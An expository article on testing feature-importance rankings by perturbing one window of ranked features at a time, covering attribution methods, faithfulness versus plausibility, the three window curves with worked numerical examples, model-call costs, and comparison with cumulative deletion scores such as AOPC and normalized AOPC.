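# Testing feature-importance rankings by perturbing one window of ranked features at a time

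## Feature rankings and what it means for one to be faithful

A feature-importance ranking lists the inputs to a machine-learning model in order of how much each one contributed to the model's output. People who build or audit models use such rankings to find out which inputs a prediction depended on, such as the words in a medical record that led to a diagnosis code or the entries in a loan application that led to a refusal. A ranking can have the right features near the top and still be in the wrong order. In the window test, an evaluator checks the order by perturbing the features at a few neighbouring ranks at a time, from the top of the list to the bottom, and seeing whether the effect on the model's output changes steadily.

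The scores behind a ranking come from an attribution method. An attribution gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) formally defines this contribution relative to a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. For an image model, the baseline might be a black image.

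Suppose a classifier takes a hospital discharge note and returns a probability that the patient had septicemia, an infection of the blood. For one note it returns 0.90, and for an empty note 0.10. An attribution method might divide the difference of 0.80 among the words like this:

| Word in the note | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| sepsis | 0.45 | 1 |
| antibiotics | 0.25 | 2 |
| hypothyroidism | 0.12 | 3 |
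| tablet | 0.10 | 4 |
| daily | 0.03 | 5 |
| afebrile | −0.15 | 6 |

The ranking is the last column. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, define it as the ordering of features from largest to smallest weight, and note that only some methods produce negative weights. This affects the order. "Afebrile" means without fever, so it counts against septicemia and comes last here, but it would come third if the features were sorted by absolute weight.

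### Three methods and the Shapley value

Three attribution methods recur in work on the window test. The simplest, feature permutation, shuffles only one feature's values among the examples in a batch and measures how much the model's output or error changes. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, trace the idea to Leo Breiman's random forests and express a feature's importance as a ratio. A value of 2 means that shuffling the feature doubles the model's error, and a value of 1 means that the error doesn't change.

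Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, works on one input at a time. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x, adds up the gradient (the rate at which the output F responds to feature i) along the way, and multiplies the result by how far the feature moved:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

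The scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline, as in the table above.

Gradient SHAP approximates the Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. If we add the features to the baseline one at a time, in some order, we can credit each feature with the change in output when it is added. A feature's Shapley value is its credit averaged over all possible orders.

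For a note containing only the words "sepsis" and "antibiotics", the classifier returns 0.10 with neither word present, 0.60 with "sepsis" alone, 0.30 with "antibiotics" alone and 0.90 with both. If "sepsis" is added first, it raises the output by 0.50, and "antibiotics" then raises it by 0.30. If "antibiotics" is added first, it raises the output by 0.20, and "sepsis" then raises it by 0.60. The average contributions are 0.55 for "sepsis" and 0.25 for "antibiotics", which sum to the total increase of 0.80. Together, the two words raise the output by 0.10 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the averaging splits that surplus evenly between them.

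Computing Shapley values exactly means averaging over every order of the features, and ten words have more than 3.6 million orders, so the values are approximated in practice. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought Shapley values into wide use for explaining single predictions, under the name SHAP. Gradient SHAP estimates them by adding noise to the input, picking a random baseline from a collection, and computing the gradient at a random point on the line between the two. It multiplies that gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, then averages the results over many such draws. The method is based on expected gradients, which average integrated gradients over baselines from the data and were introduced in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues,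 2019). According to the *Algorithm Descriptions* for Captum, a widely used software library for attribution, the result approximates SHAP values on the assumption that the features are independent and that the explanation is linear between the input and the baselines. The independence assumption does not hold for words in a clinical note.

These methods can disagree even when none of them contains a mistake. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, since it is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each number half the credit, because whichever number is switched from its baseline value to its input value second produces the whole change in the output. So even for a function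 this simple, one method ranks the first number above the second and the other reports a tie. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Whether a ranking is right can therefore depend on which reasonable meaning of "true contribution" is used.

### One input or a whole dataset

The ranking in the table is for a single note. Analysts often want one ranking for the whole model, which they usually get by averaging scores over many inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the mean absolute SHAP value as an example of this kind of global importance. Without the absolute values, the scores for a word that raises the probability in half the notes and lowers it in the other half could average out to zero.

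Feature permutation ranks features across a dataset. It needs a batch of examples, because a single example leaves nothing to shuffle, and Fisher and colleagues define their ratio over a whole population of cases. Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP can score a single input, so an analyst who uses them can rank features for one input or for the whole dataset.

Two features can rank in one order across a dataset and in the opposite order within a single note. Suppose that "daily" scores 0.03 in each of fifty notes, while "diarrhea" scores 0.50 in one note and is absent from the rest. The averages are 0.03 and 0.01, so "daily" ranks higher for the dataset, but "diarrhea" scores far higher in the one note that contains both. An evaluator who tests the dataset ranking on that note will find it out of order because of the averaging, even though nothing is wrong with the scores.

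### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. But a neural network's reasoning process is hard to specify, let alone compare with a list of words. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, treat faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input, which is easier to measure. In this sense, a ranking is faithful if its order matches how much the model's output depends on each feature.

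Plausibility, a different property, is how convincing the explanation is to people. The top of the table above looks plausible, since any clinician would expect "sepsis" and "antibiotics" to point towards septicemia. "Tablet" looks like noise, but if the classifier relies heavily on a statistical link between that word and the diagnosis, a faithful ranking has to put "tablet" near the top.

Work on clinical notes shows how easily a plausible ranking can be mistaken for a faithful one. In *Benchmarking Interpretability in Healthcare Using Pattern Discovery and Disentanglement*, Zhou, Takeuchi and colleagues (2025) applied all three methods to a network that assigns diagnosis codes to discharge summaries. "Hypothyroidism" scored fairly high for septicemia under two of the methods. They remark that the condition often accompanies sepsis, and conclude that the methods had assembled "reasonable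 tokens". That judgement is about medicine and would be just as sound if the network had ignored the word, so they tested faithfulness separately.

Measuring plausibility requires human judgment. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) describes an earlier evaluation in which a clinician annotated text snippets that several coding models had produced as explanations. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) compares the words that three diagnosis-coding models weighted most heavily with the passages that human annotators had marked, and reports that the two do not align, with matches on whole spans of text close to zero. Such a poor match is compatible with perfect faithfulness, because the models may really have used those words to make their predictions.

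Jacovi and Goldberg think that confusing the two properties is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge is worse off than with no explanation. Shanklin and colleagues make a similar point about a clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. An unfaithful explanation could lead the clinician to rely on the model for the wrong reasons.

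Checking whether an explanation helps people make better decisions also doesn't test whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlights content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

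Faithfulness is also relative to one trained model. Caraker and colleagues describe a credit model with two strongly correlated inputs, annual income and debt-to-income ratio. When the model is retrained on the same data with a different random seed, either input can rank higher, with roughly equal probability. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this kind of instability. Both rankings may be faithful, each to its own model, but they can't both be correct about which input matters more for loan repayment.

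### Why there is no answer key

For a few models, each feature's contribution can be calculated directly from the model. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Deep networks have no such known contributions to check a ranking against. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) state that there is no ground-truth attribution.

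Experts can't supply the missing ground truth. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Passages that experts mark as relevant can't serve as ground truth either, because they show what the model should use, and an explanation must also be accurate when the model makes mistakes.

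So evaluators rely on experiments in which they change the input and observe the output. If "sepsis" really accounts for most of the prediction, deleting it should lower the probability a good deal, while deleting "daily" should hardly change it. These experiments require no human opinion about the words, only the ability to run the model again. However, Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that separated a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or from side effects of altering the data, so they turned to mathematical axioms. Shanklin and colleagues also prove that three common faithfulness scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, so which explanation is judged more faithful depends partly on the choice of experiment.

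Jacovi and Goldberg would not expect any method to be faithful in every case. An explanation loses information because it simplifies the model, so someone who looks hard enough can always find an input where it fails. They recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which suits an experiment that produces a number or a curve better than one that produces only a pass or fail.

### The right features and the right order

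An attribution method can find the important features but rank them in the wrong order. Suppose the table lists its first five words in the true order of their importance to the classifier, from "sepsis" down to "daily", and a second method ranks the same five words in reverse. Deleting the top five words leaves the same shortened note under both rankings, so the probability drops by the same amount and the two methods get the same score. Repeating the deletion at several cut-offs captures some of the order, but averaging the results into one score hides where in the list the ranking is wrong.

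Zhou and colleagues found that feature permutation and Gradient SHAP picked out similar groups of words in clinical notes but ordered the words within those groups differently. They therefore assessed separately how well each method grouped the important features and how well it conveyed the importance of each one. The same pattern appears outside clinical notes. Sarpong and Commey write that methods often agree on the coarse features but disagree, sometimes sharply, on their relative order. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical order.

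The order of a ranking matters because readers stop early, so it determines which features they see. A lender in the United States that turns down an applicant must give the "principal reasons", and a clinician may look at only the top three of two hundred ranked words.

Features may not always have one right order. Suppose a classifier adds 0.6 to its output only when "clostridium" and "difficile" both occur, and adds 0.2 whenever "diarrhea" occurs. The best single word to keep is "diarrhea", but the best pair is "clostridium" and "difficile". *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) makes the general point that giving a single map of scores for an input assumes an ordering of the features; without one, a method would have to report a different map for each number of features kept.

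The window test checks the order of features in a given ranking. It perturbs ranks 1 to 5, then separately ranks 6 to 10, and so on down the list, and compares the effects. This comparison may reveal where in the ranking a block of words is misplaced.

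## The window test, step by step

To run the window test, an evaluator needs a trained model, some samples, a ranking of the input features and a window size. Zhou and colleagues used windows of five features. They turned each discharge summary into a fixed-length list of numbers. In two of their datasets, the list has 250 entries, which measure how prominent particular words or word pairs are in the summary. In another, it has 50 entries, which measure how much the summary deals with particular topics. The network takes this list and returns a probability for each of ten diagnosis codes.

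With n features, windows of w features and N samples, the test goes like this:

1. Run the model on every sample as it stands and store the class probabilities.
2. Cut the ranking into windows. Window 1 holds ranks 1 to w, window 2 holds ranks w + 1 to 2w, and so on to the bottom.
3. Pick a window and alter every sample in one of three ways: remove the features in the window, remove all the features outside it, or add random noise to the features in it.
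4. Run the model on the altered samples and measure the distance between the new class probabilities and the stored ones.
5. Average the distances over the samples to get one point on the curve.
6. Restore the original samples and repeat steps 3 to 5 for the next window.
7. Plot the averages against window position.

Each ranking has three curves, one for each kind of alteration. Because of step 6, every point reflects only one window, whereas in a cumulative curve the features removed earlier would stay removed.

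If the whole dataset shares one ranking, window 1 contains the same features for every input. In Zhou and colleagues' notation, each input has its own set of important features. But feature permutation can't rank features for a single input, so they probably used a shared ranking for at least some of their curves.

If w does not divide n evenly, the last window has fewer features. Removing fewer features usually changes the output less, so the comprehensiveness curve tends to dip at the end for a reason unrelated to the ranking. A window size of five divides both 250 and 50 evenly.

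*On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same procedure for images. The method sorts the pixels by attribution score, cuts them into K groups of equal size, and replaces one group at a time with the image's mean value. Because K is fixed, a larger image has larger groups but needs no extra runs.

### The three curves

Write p(x) for the class probabilities that the model returns for input x, W<sub>k</sub> for the features in window k, and d for a distance between two sets of probabilities. The height of the comprehensiveness curve at window k is

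$$\text{Comp}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d\big(p(x_i),\; p(x_i \setminus W_k)\big)$$

where $x_i \setminus W_k$ is sample i without the features in the window. If the ranking is faithful, the output depends most on the features in window 1, so removing them should change the probabilities most. Removing each later window should matter less, and the curve should fall.

For the sufficiency curve, the evaluator keeps the window and removes everything else:

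$$\text{Suff}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d\big(p(x_i),\; p(x_i|_{W_k})\big)$$

A small distance now means that the few remaining features nearly reproduce the original output. The distance should be smallest for the top window and grow as the remaining features matter less, so the curve should rise. The name "sufficiency curve" is confusing because a high value means that the window is *not* sufficient. The alteration is also drastic, since with 250 features and windows of five, every altered note loses 245 features.

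For the sensitivity curve, the evaluator adds noise ε to the features in the window and leaves the others alone:

$$\text{Sens}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d\big(p(x_i),\; p(x_i + \varepsilon_{W_k})\big)$$

The same amount of noise should change the output more when it is added to features the model relies on heavily, so this curve should fall too.

The first two names come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for language models that give supporting snippets of text along with their predictions. *ERASER* defines comprehensiveness as the drop in the predicted class's probability after removing the snippets, and sufficiency as the drop after keeping only the snippets. To score a full ranking of words, it averages the drops for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

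Zhou and colleagues' formulas follow this averaging scheme, which they used to give each attribution method a single overall score. They described the window version only in words. In a list of 250 words, the windows cover all 250, but the largest of the five groups is the top 125, so the bottom half of the ranking never enters the overall score.

### An example with six features

Suppose a model adds up the contributions of six features, which are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so its output is 21. A removed feature contributes nothing. We measure distance as the absolute difference between two outputs, and divide the correct ranking into windows of two features.

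Removing the first window lowers the output by 6 + 5 = 11. Removing the second lowers it by 7, and removing the third lowers it by 3, so the comprehensiveness curve is 11, 7, 3. Keeping only the first window leaves an output of 11, which is 10 short of the original. Keeping only the second leaves 7, 14 short, and keeping only the third leaves 3, 18 short. The sufficiency curve is therefore 10, 14, 18.

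The two values add up to 21 at each window. The sum is constant across windows for any additive model with positive contributions, because the amount lost by removing a window equals the amount that remains when the evaluator keeps only that window. The sufficiency curve is then the comprehensiveness curve turned upside down, so it provides a separate check only when the model is not additive.

For the sensitivity curve, suppose that each feature has the value 1, so that its contribution equals its weight, and add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. For a window with weights a and b, the average absolute change in the output is

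$$0.1\,\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$$

which gives 0.62, 0.40 and 0.18. This curve falls as well, though its proportions differ from those of the comprehensiveness curve.

Now suppose the attribution method wrongly swaps two features. The table shows how three different swaps affect the curves.

| Ranking, by true contribution | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 (correct) | 11, 7, 3 | 10, 14, 18 |
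| **3**, 5, 4, **6**, 2, 1 | 8, 10, 3 | 13, 11, 18 |
| 6, **4**, **5**, 3, 2, 1 | 10, 8, 3 | 11, 13, 18 |
| **5**, **6**, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 11, 7, 3 | 10, 14, 18 |

Swapping the features worth 6 and 3 moves the most important one into the second window. The comprehensiveness curve then peaks at window 2 and the sufficiency curve dips there, so an evaluator would see that a feature in the second window should be ranked higher. The curves don't show which of that window's two features it is.

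Swapping the features worth 5 and 4 also moves a feature across a window boundary, but the curves keep their expected directions. Comprehensiveness goes from 11, 7, 3 to 10, 8, 3, which looks like a pass because an evaluator never has the correct curve to compare it with.

A swap between neighbouring windows reverses the trend if it shrinks the gap between their totals by more than the gap's original size. If the two features differ by δ, the swap lowers the upper window's total by δ and raises the lower window's by δ, so the gap shrinks by 2δ. In the correct ranking, the totals of the first two windows are 4 apart. Swapping 5 and 4 shrinks the gap by 2, which leaves the trend intact, while swapping 6 and 3 shrinks it by 6 and reverses the trend.

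A strictly falling comprehensiveness curve is therefore weak evidence that the exact order is correct. Of the 720 possible orders of the six features, 80 produce such a curve, and only 8 of those put the right pair of features in every window.

### Swaps inside a window

The last row of the table swaps the features worth 6 and 5, and neither curve changes. The evaluator removes or keeps the whole window at once, so the altered input is the same whichever feature comes first. This would also be true if the model weren't additive. With noise, the individual draws may differ, but the expected height of the curve stays the same.

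The test can't check the order of features within a window. Five features can be ordered in 120 ways, and a ranking of 50 features has ten windows of five, so about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> rankings would produce exactly the same removal curves. This limitation matters most at the top of the ranking, because a reader who looks only at the first three features depends on the order within the first window.

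Smaller windows reduce the problem. With windows of one feature, the comprehensiveness curve in the example becomes 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, and every swap changes the curve. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) includes a similar metric, a correlation score that, according to its formula, removes each word of a text on its own and compares the resulting probabilities with the words' attribution scores.

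### Which distance?

Anyone who wants to repeat the test has to fill some gaps in the description. Shanklin and colleagues divide a faithfulness test into the inputs it compares, the rule for judging the model's response to each comparison, and the rule for combining the judgements. In the window test, the rule for judging the response is the distance d, which Zhou and colleagues don't define. They refer to the "mean distance of class probabilities", which could mean several things.

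The formulas they print for their overall scores use a plain difference, the original probability of a class minus the new one, which can be negative. DeYoung and colleagues point out that a negative comprehensiveness value means the model became more confident after losing the supposed evidence. An absolute difference hides the direction of the change, and this can change the result of the test. Suppose the last contribution in the example is −10 instead of 1. The ranking from highest to lowest is still correct, and the plain differences fall steadily, from 11 to 7 to −8. The absolute differences are 11, 7 and 8, so the curve turns up at the end and the ranking seems to contain a mistake.

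Squaring the difference can change the result again. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) write ten faithfulness metrics in a common notation and let the user choose how to measure change, giving the absolute difference and half the squared difference as examples. Suppose removing one window changes the probability by 0.10 in each of ten notes, while removing another changes it by 0.60 in one note and has no effect on the other nine. The mean absolute differences are 0.10 and 0.06, so the first window seems more important. The means of half the squared differences are 0.005 and 0.018, so the second seems more important. Neither ranking is wrong, but squaring gives more weight to large changes, so a window that strongly affects a few notes can outrank one that slightly affects many.

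It is also unclear how the distance calculation uses the ten diagnosis codes. Zhou and colleagues discuss the curves one diagnosis at a time, but a curve for septicemia could track the probability of septicemia alone, or all ten probabilities for the notes of patients who had septicemia. Wu and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by measuring only how far the probability of the model's originally predicted class drops.

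### What goes into the model with the noise?

More basically, the printed sensitivity formula does not make clear what input the model receives. It subtracts $m(r_{ik}^*)_j$ from the original probability of class j, where m is the model and $r_{ik}^*$ stands for the top features of input i with Gaussian noise applied. Read literally, the model receives only the noised features, just as it receives only the selected features in the sufficiency formula. The formula could also mean that the model receives the whole input, with noise on the selected features.

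Zhou and colleagues take the idea of sensitivity from *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2021), where it clearly refers to the whole input. Yin and colleagues perturb the numerical representations of the important words, leave all other words unchanged, and look for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Zhou and colleagues replace that search with random noise and measure the change in probability.

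The expected direction of the sensitivity curve also supports the whole-input reading. If the model in the six-feature example received only the noised window, its output would be about 11, 7 or 3, and the distances from 21 would be about 10, 14 and 18. The curve would then rise, like the sufficiency curve. Zhou and colleagues expect it to fall, and they count a higher overall sensitivity score as better. Both statements make sense if the model receives the whole input, but they don't prove that the code worked this way.

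Under the whole-input reading, the evaluator also has to discard the sign of each difference before averaging to get the falling curve of 0.62, 0.40 and 0.18. In an additive model, random noise raises the output as often as it lowers it, so plain differences average to zero at every window and the curve is flat. The printed formula uses plain differences, so it can't produce the expected curve for this model under either reading.

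Zhou and colleagues also don't state what value replaces a removed feature or how large the noise is. In the paper's published peer reviews, neither reviewer asked about the distance, the windows or the sensitivity formula.

### How many model calls the test needs

The test needs only the model's outputs, so its cost is easy to count. With n features and windows of size w, there are K = ⌈n/w⌉ windows, where the brackets mean rounding up. Each sample needs one call for the original input and K calls for the altered ones:

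$$\text{calls for one curve} = N(1 + K), \qquad \text{calls for all three} = N(1 + 3K)$$

For 250 features and windows of five, K is 50, so one curve takes 51 calls per sample and all three take 151. For the 50 topics, one curve takes 11 calls and all three take 31. Averaging the sensitivity curve over R draws of noise brings the total to N(1 + 2K + RK) calls, or 601 per sample with ten draws and 250 features. These counts exclude the computation of the attributions.

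Zhou and colleagues use ten diagnosis codes covering about 52,000 records and set aside 20% of the data for testing. Running all three curves on a test set that size, with one draw of noise, would take about 1.6 million model calls for one attribution method and 4.7 million for three. This is manageable for a small network that takes 250 numbers, especially since the altered inputs can be run in batches. For a large language model with long inputs, the evaluator would probably have to use fewer samples or wider windows.

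Chan and colleagues counted the model calls needed for several other faithfulness metrics. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, computed at five top percentages, each took five calls per text, whatever its length. The correlation score took one call per word or word fragment, an average of 193 on a set of film reviews. A window curve with w = 5 would need about 39 altered inputs for a review of that length. For a single sentence of about 20 words, it would need four or five, about as many as the comprehensiveness or sufficiency score.

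Widening the windows from five features to ten would halve the number of altered inputs, but the test would then be unable to distinguish between 3.6 million possible orders within each window, instead of 120.

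## One window at a time against cumulative removal

In the window test, the evaluator restores each window before removing the next. Cumulative removal, an older and much more common design, leaves the removed features out, so the input loses more features at every step. Most published faithfulness scores summarise a curve produced by cumulative removal, including the overall scores that Zhou and colleagues gave each attribution method.

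### From image regions to words

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, introduced the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. They rank small regions of an image from most to least relevant and scramble them in that order. If r<sub>k</sub> is the region at rank k and g replaces a region's pixels with random values, the altered images are

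$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g\big(x^{(k-1)}, r_k\big)$$

Each altered image starts from the one before it, which makes the procedure cumulative. The score is the average fall in the model's output f over L steps and over all images (the angle brackets stand for the average over images):

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle$$

The term for k = 0 is always zero, because nothing has changed yet. If the ranking starts with the regions that the model depends on most, the output falls early and the AOPC is large.

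Samek and colleagues used regions of 9 by 9 pixels and stopped after 100, or 15.7% of the image. They explained that the order of the irrelevant regions did not matter for their purpose. So they designed the AOPC to test only the top of a ranking.

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) removed pixels cumulatively until none were left. For their deletion curve, they set pixels to a constant value, most important first, and plotted the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed. A small area under this curve is good. For their insertion curve, they started from a blurred copy of the image and restored the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. They used both curves to test their own attribution method, RISE, which scores pixels by running the model on thousands of randomly masked copies of an image. With a standard image network, RISE had a deletion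 area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM, which uses the network's gradients.

DeYoung and colleagues adapted the AOPC to text. Because their documents differ greatly in length, they remove percentages of the words instead of a fixed number:

$$\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|} m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j$$

Here m(x)<sub>j</sub> is the probability of the predicted class j, B is the set of five cut-offs (1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%), and r<sub>k</sub> is all the words down to cut-off k. This formula divides by 6, but Zhou and colleagues divide by 5, so their comprehensiveness score is 20% higher for the same drops in probability.

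The five groups of words overlap. The top 1% belongs to all of them, the next 4% to four, and the words between 20% and 50% to only one. If the effects of the words add up, the score counts the top 1% five times. Samek and colleagues' AOPC also gives more weight to the regions scrambled first, since they stay scrambled in every later term. According to *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), the first few pixels largely determine both the deletion and the insertion score. In a window curve, each window contributes to only one point.

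### Use in 2025 and 2026

Cumulative scores remain the usual way to measure faithfulness. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (October 2026) even trains a network to produce rankings that maximize insertion area. *CID* (2025) applies comprehensiveness and sufficiency to tables of medical data, removing or keeping the top l features. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports both scores, at cut-offs from 10% to 50%, for models that predict whether hospital patients will die.

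Studies also differ in how far down the ranking they go. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that most studies compute the insertion and deletion curves over every pixel, but some stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50% of pixels. Two deletion scores may therefore cover quite different parts of a ranking.

Tests that remove one group of features at a time are rarer. Wu and colleagues' SaCo score for image models comes from such a test. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations for models that read documents, includes a test that replaces one group at a time and correlates the changes in output with the groups' attribution scores. That correlation depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, whereas the window test uses only the order.

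### The same names for different removals

The same ranking can have two different sufficiency scores, because the name of the score doesn't specify which features the evaluator removed. DeYoung and colleagues compute sufficiency by keeping only the top-ranked words. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, remove words from the bottom of the ranking upwards and average over every step. The two procedures overlap, since keeping the top 10% leaves the same text as removing the bottom 90%. But DeYoung and colleagues never keep more than half the words, while Edin and colleagues also count the steps at which only a few low-ranked words are missing.

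"Deletion" is also ambiguous about the order of removal. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* describes its deletion curve as removing features in order of decreasing relevance, but its formula removes the most relevant features last. With this order and the same replacement value, the deletion area is exactly one minus the insertion area, so the second curve adds no information. In Petsiuk and colleagues' version, which removes the most relevant pixels first, the two curves are separate checks unless the model is additive. A catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, states the general rule that adding features from the top of the ranking down is equivalent to deleting them from the bottom up.

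Verbal descriptions of a metric can also mislead. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) credits comprehensiveness to DeYoung and colleagues but describes it as a check that low-weight features are unnecessary, whereas DeYoung and colleagues remove the high-weight features.

The window test's curves can also confuse readers because they run in the opposite direction from cumulative curves with the same names. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) notes that cumulative comprehensiveness rises as the evaluator removes more words. In the window test, the comprehensiveness curve should fall.

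| Score or curve | Input at step k | Expected if the ranking is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion (Petsiuk and colleagues) | All but the top k pixels | Small area |
| Insertion (Petsiuk and colleagues) | Only the top k pixels | Large area |
| Comprehensiveness (DeYoung and colleagues) | All but the words above cut-off k | Large average drop |
| Sufficiency (DeYoung and colleagues) | Only the words above cut-off k | Small average drop |
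| Sufficiency (Edin and colleagues) | All but the bottom k words | Small average drop |
| Comprehensiveness curve, window test | All but window k | Falling curve |
| Sufficiency curve, window test | Only window k | Rising curve |

### What one step measures

Both designs begin with the same altered input, the one without window 1. After that they part ways. For a single input, the two effects of window k are

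$$\text{removed alone:}\quad f(x) - f(x \setminus W_k)$$

$$\text{removed cumulatively:}\quad f(x \setminus W_{1 \ldots k-1}) - f(x \setminus W_{1 \ldots k})$$

The window test measures what window k adds when everything else is present, while a step of the cumulative curve measures this after all the higher-ranked windows have been removed.

In an additive model, the drop from perturbing one window alone equals the amount that window adds to the cumulative drop. For the six features worth 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, taken two at a time, the window drops are 11, 7 and 3, and the cumulative drops are 11, 18 and 21.

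Classifiers are seldom additive in their probabilities, because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1. Suppose a classifier adds up each window's contribution to the log-odds and converts the total to a probability. With no features present, the log-odds are −8, and three windows contribute 6, 3 and 1. The total is 2, which is a probability of 0.881.

| | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
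| Contribution to the log-odds | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Fall in probability, removed alone | 0.863 | 0.612 | 0.150 |
| Fall in probability, removed cumulatively | 0.863 | 0.017 | 0.001 |

Removing window 1 lowers the probability to 0.018, so removing more windows can't lower it much further. The cumulative curve therefore changes sharply at the first step and then stays flat, even though window 2 has a large effect when window 1 is present.

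Suppose the attribution method puts windows 2 and 3 in the wrong order. The window curve becomes 0.863, 0.150, 0.612, and its rise at the end shows the mistake. The steps of the cumulative curve become 0.863, 0.011 and 0.006, which still decrease. The AOPC drops only from 0.656 to 0.654.

The correct order wins, as theory predicts. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) show in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* that sorting features by Shapley value gives the best possible area when the model is an increasing function of an additive one, as it is here. But the correct order wins by less than 0.002, a margin an evaluator would struggle to detect. On one of Petsiuk and colleagues' networks, the deletion score of RISE had a standard deviation of 0.0025 over three runs.

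Removing more features can even reduce the cumulative effect. In one comparison in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, removing the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the features lowered the model's output by 0.082, 0.166, 0.200, 0.176 and 0.146. Removing the features ranked between 30% and 50% therefore moved the output back towards its original value. Because the top 30% were already missing, the curve doesn't show what these lower-ranked features do in an intact record.

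### Comparing scores between models

DeYoung and colleagues noted that their scores depend on the underlying model. Edin and colleagues show how serious this is with four toy models. Each has four inputs, all equal to 1, and an output of 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$

$$f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

$$f_3 = 0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4)$$

$$f_4 = 0.7(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \land x_4)$$

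The symbol ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". For the first model, removing the inputs in the correct order lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both rankings are perfect, and the second scores higher only because its model relies on fewer inputs.

The limits also change when inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one input depends on which others are present. The best possible ranking for the "or" model scores 0.60, while the worst possible ranking for the "and" model scores 0.65. Limits differ between real networks too. On short Yelp reviews, the highest achievable score was around 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first model but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had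 compared raw scores between models.

Their remedy is to rescale each score by the limits for that model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lower limit}}{\text{upper limit} - \text{lower limit}}$$

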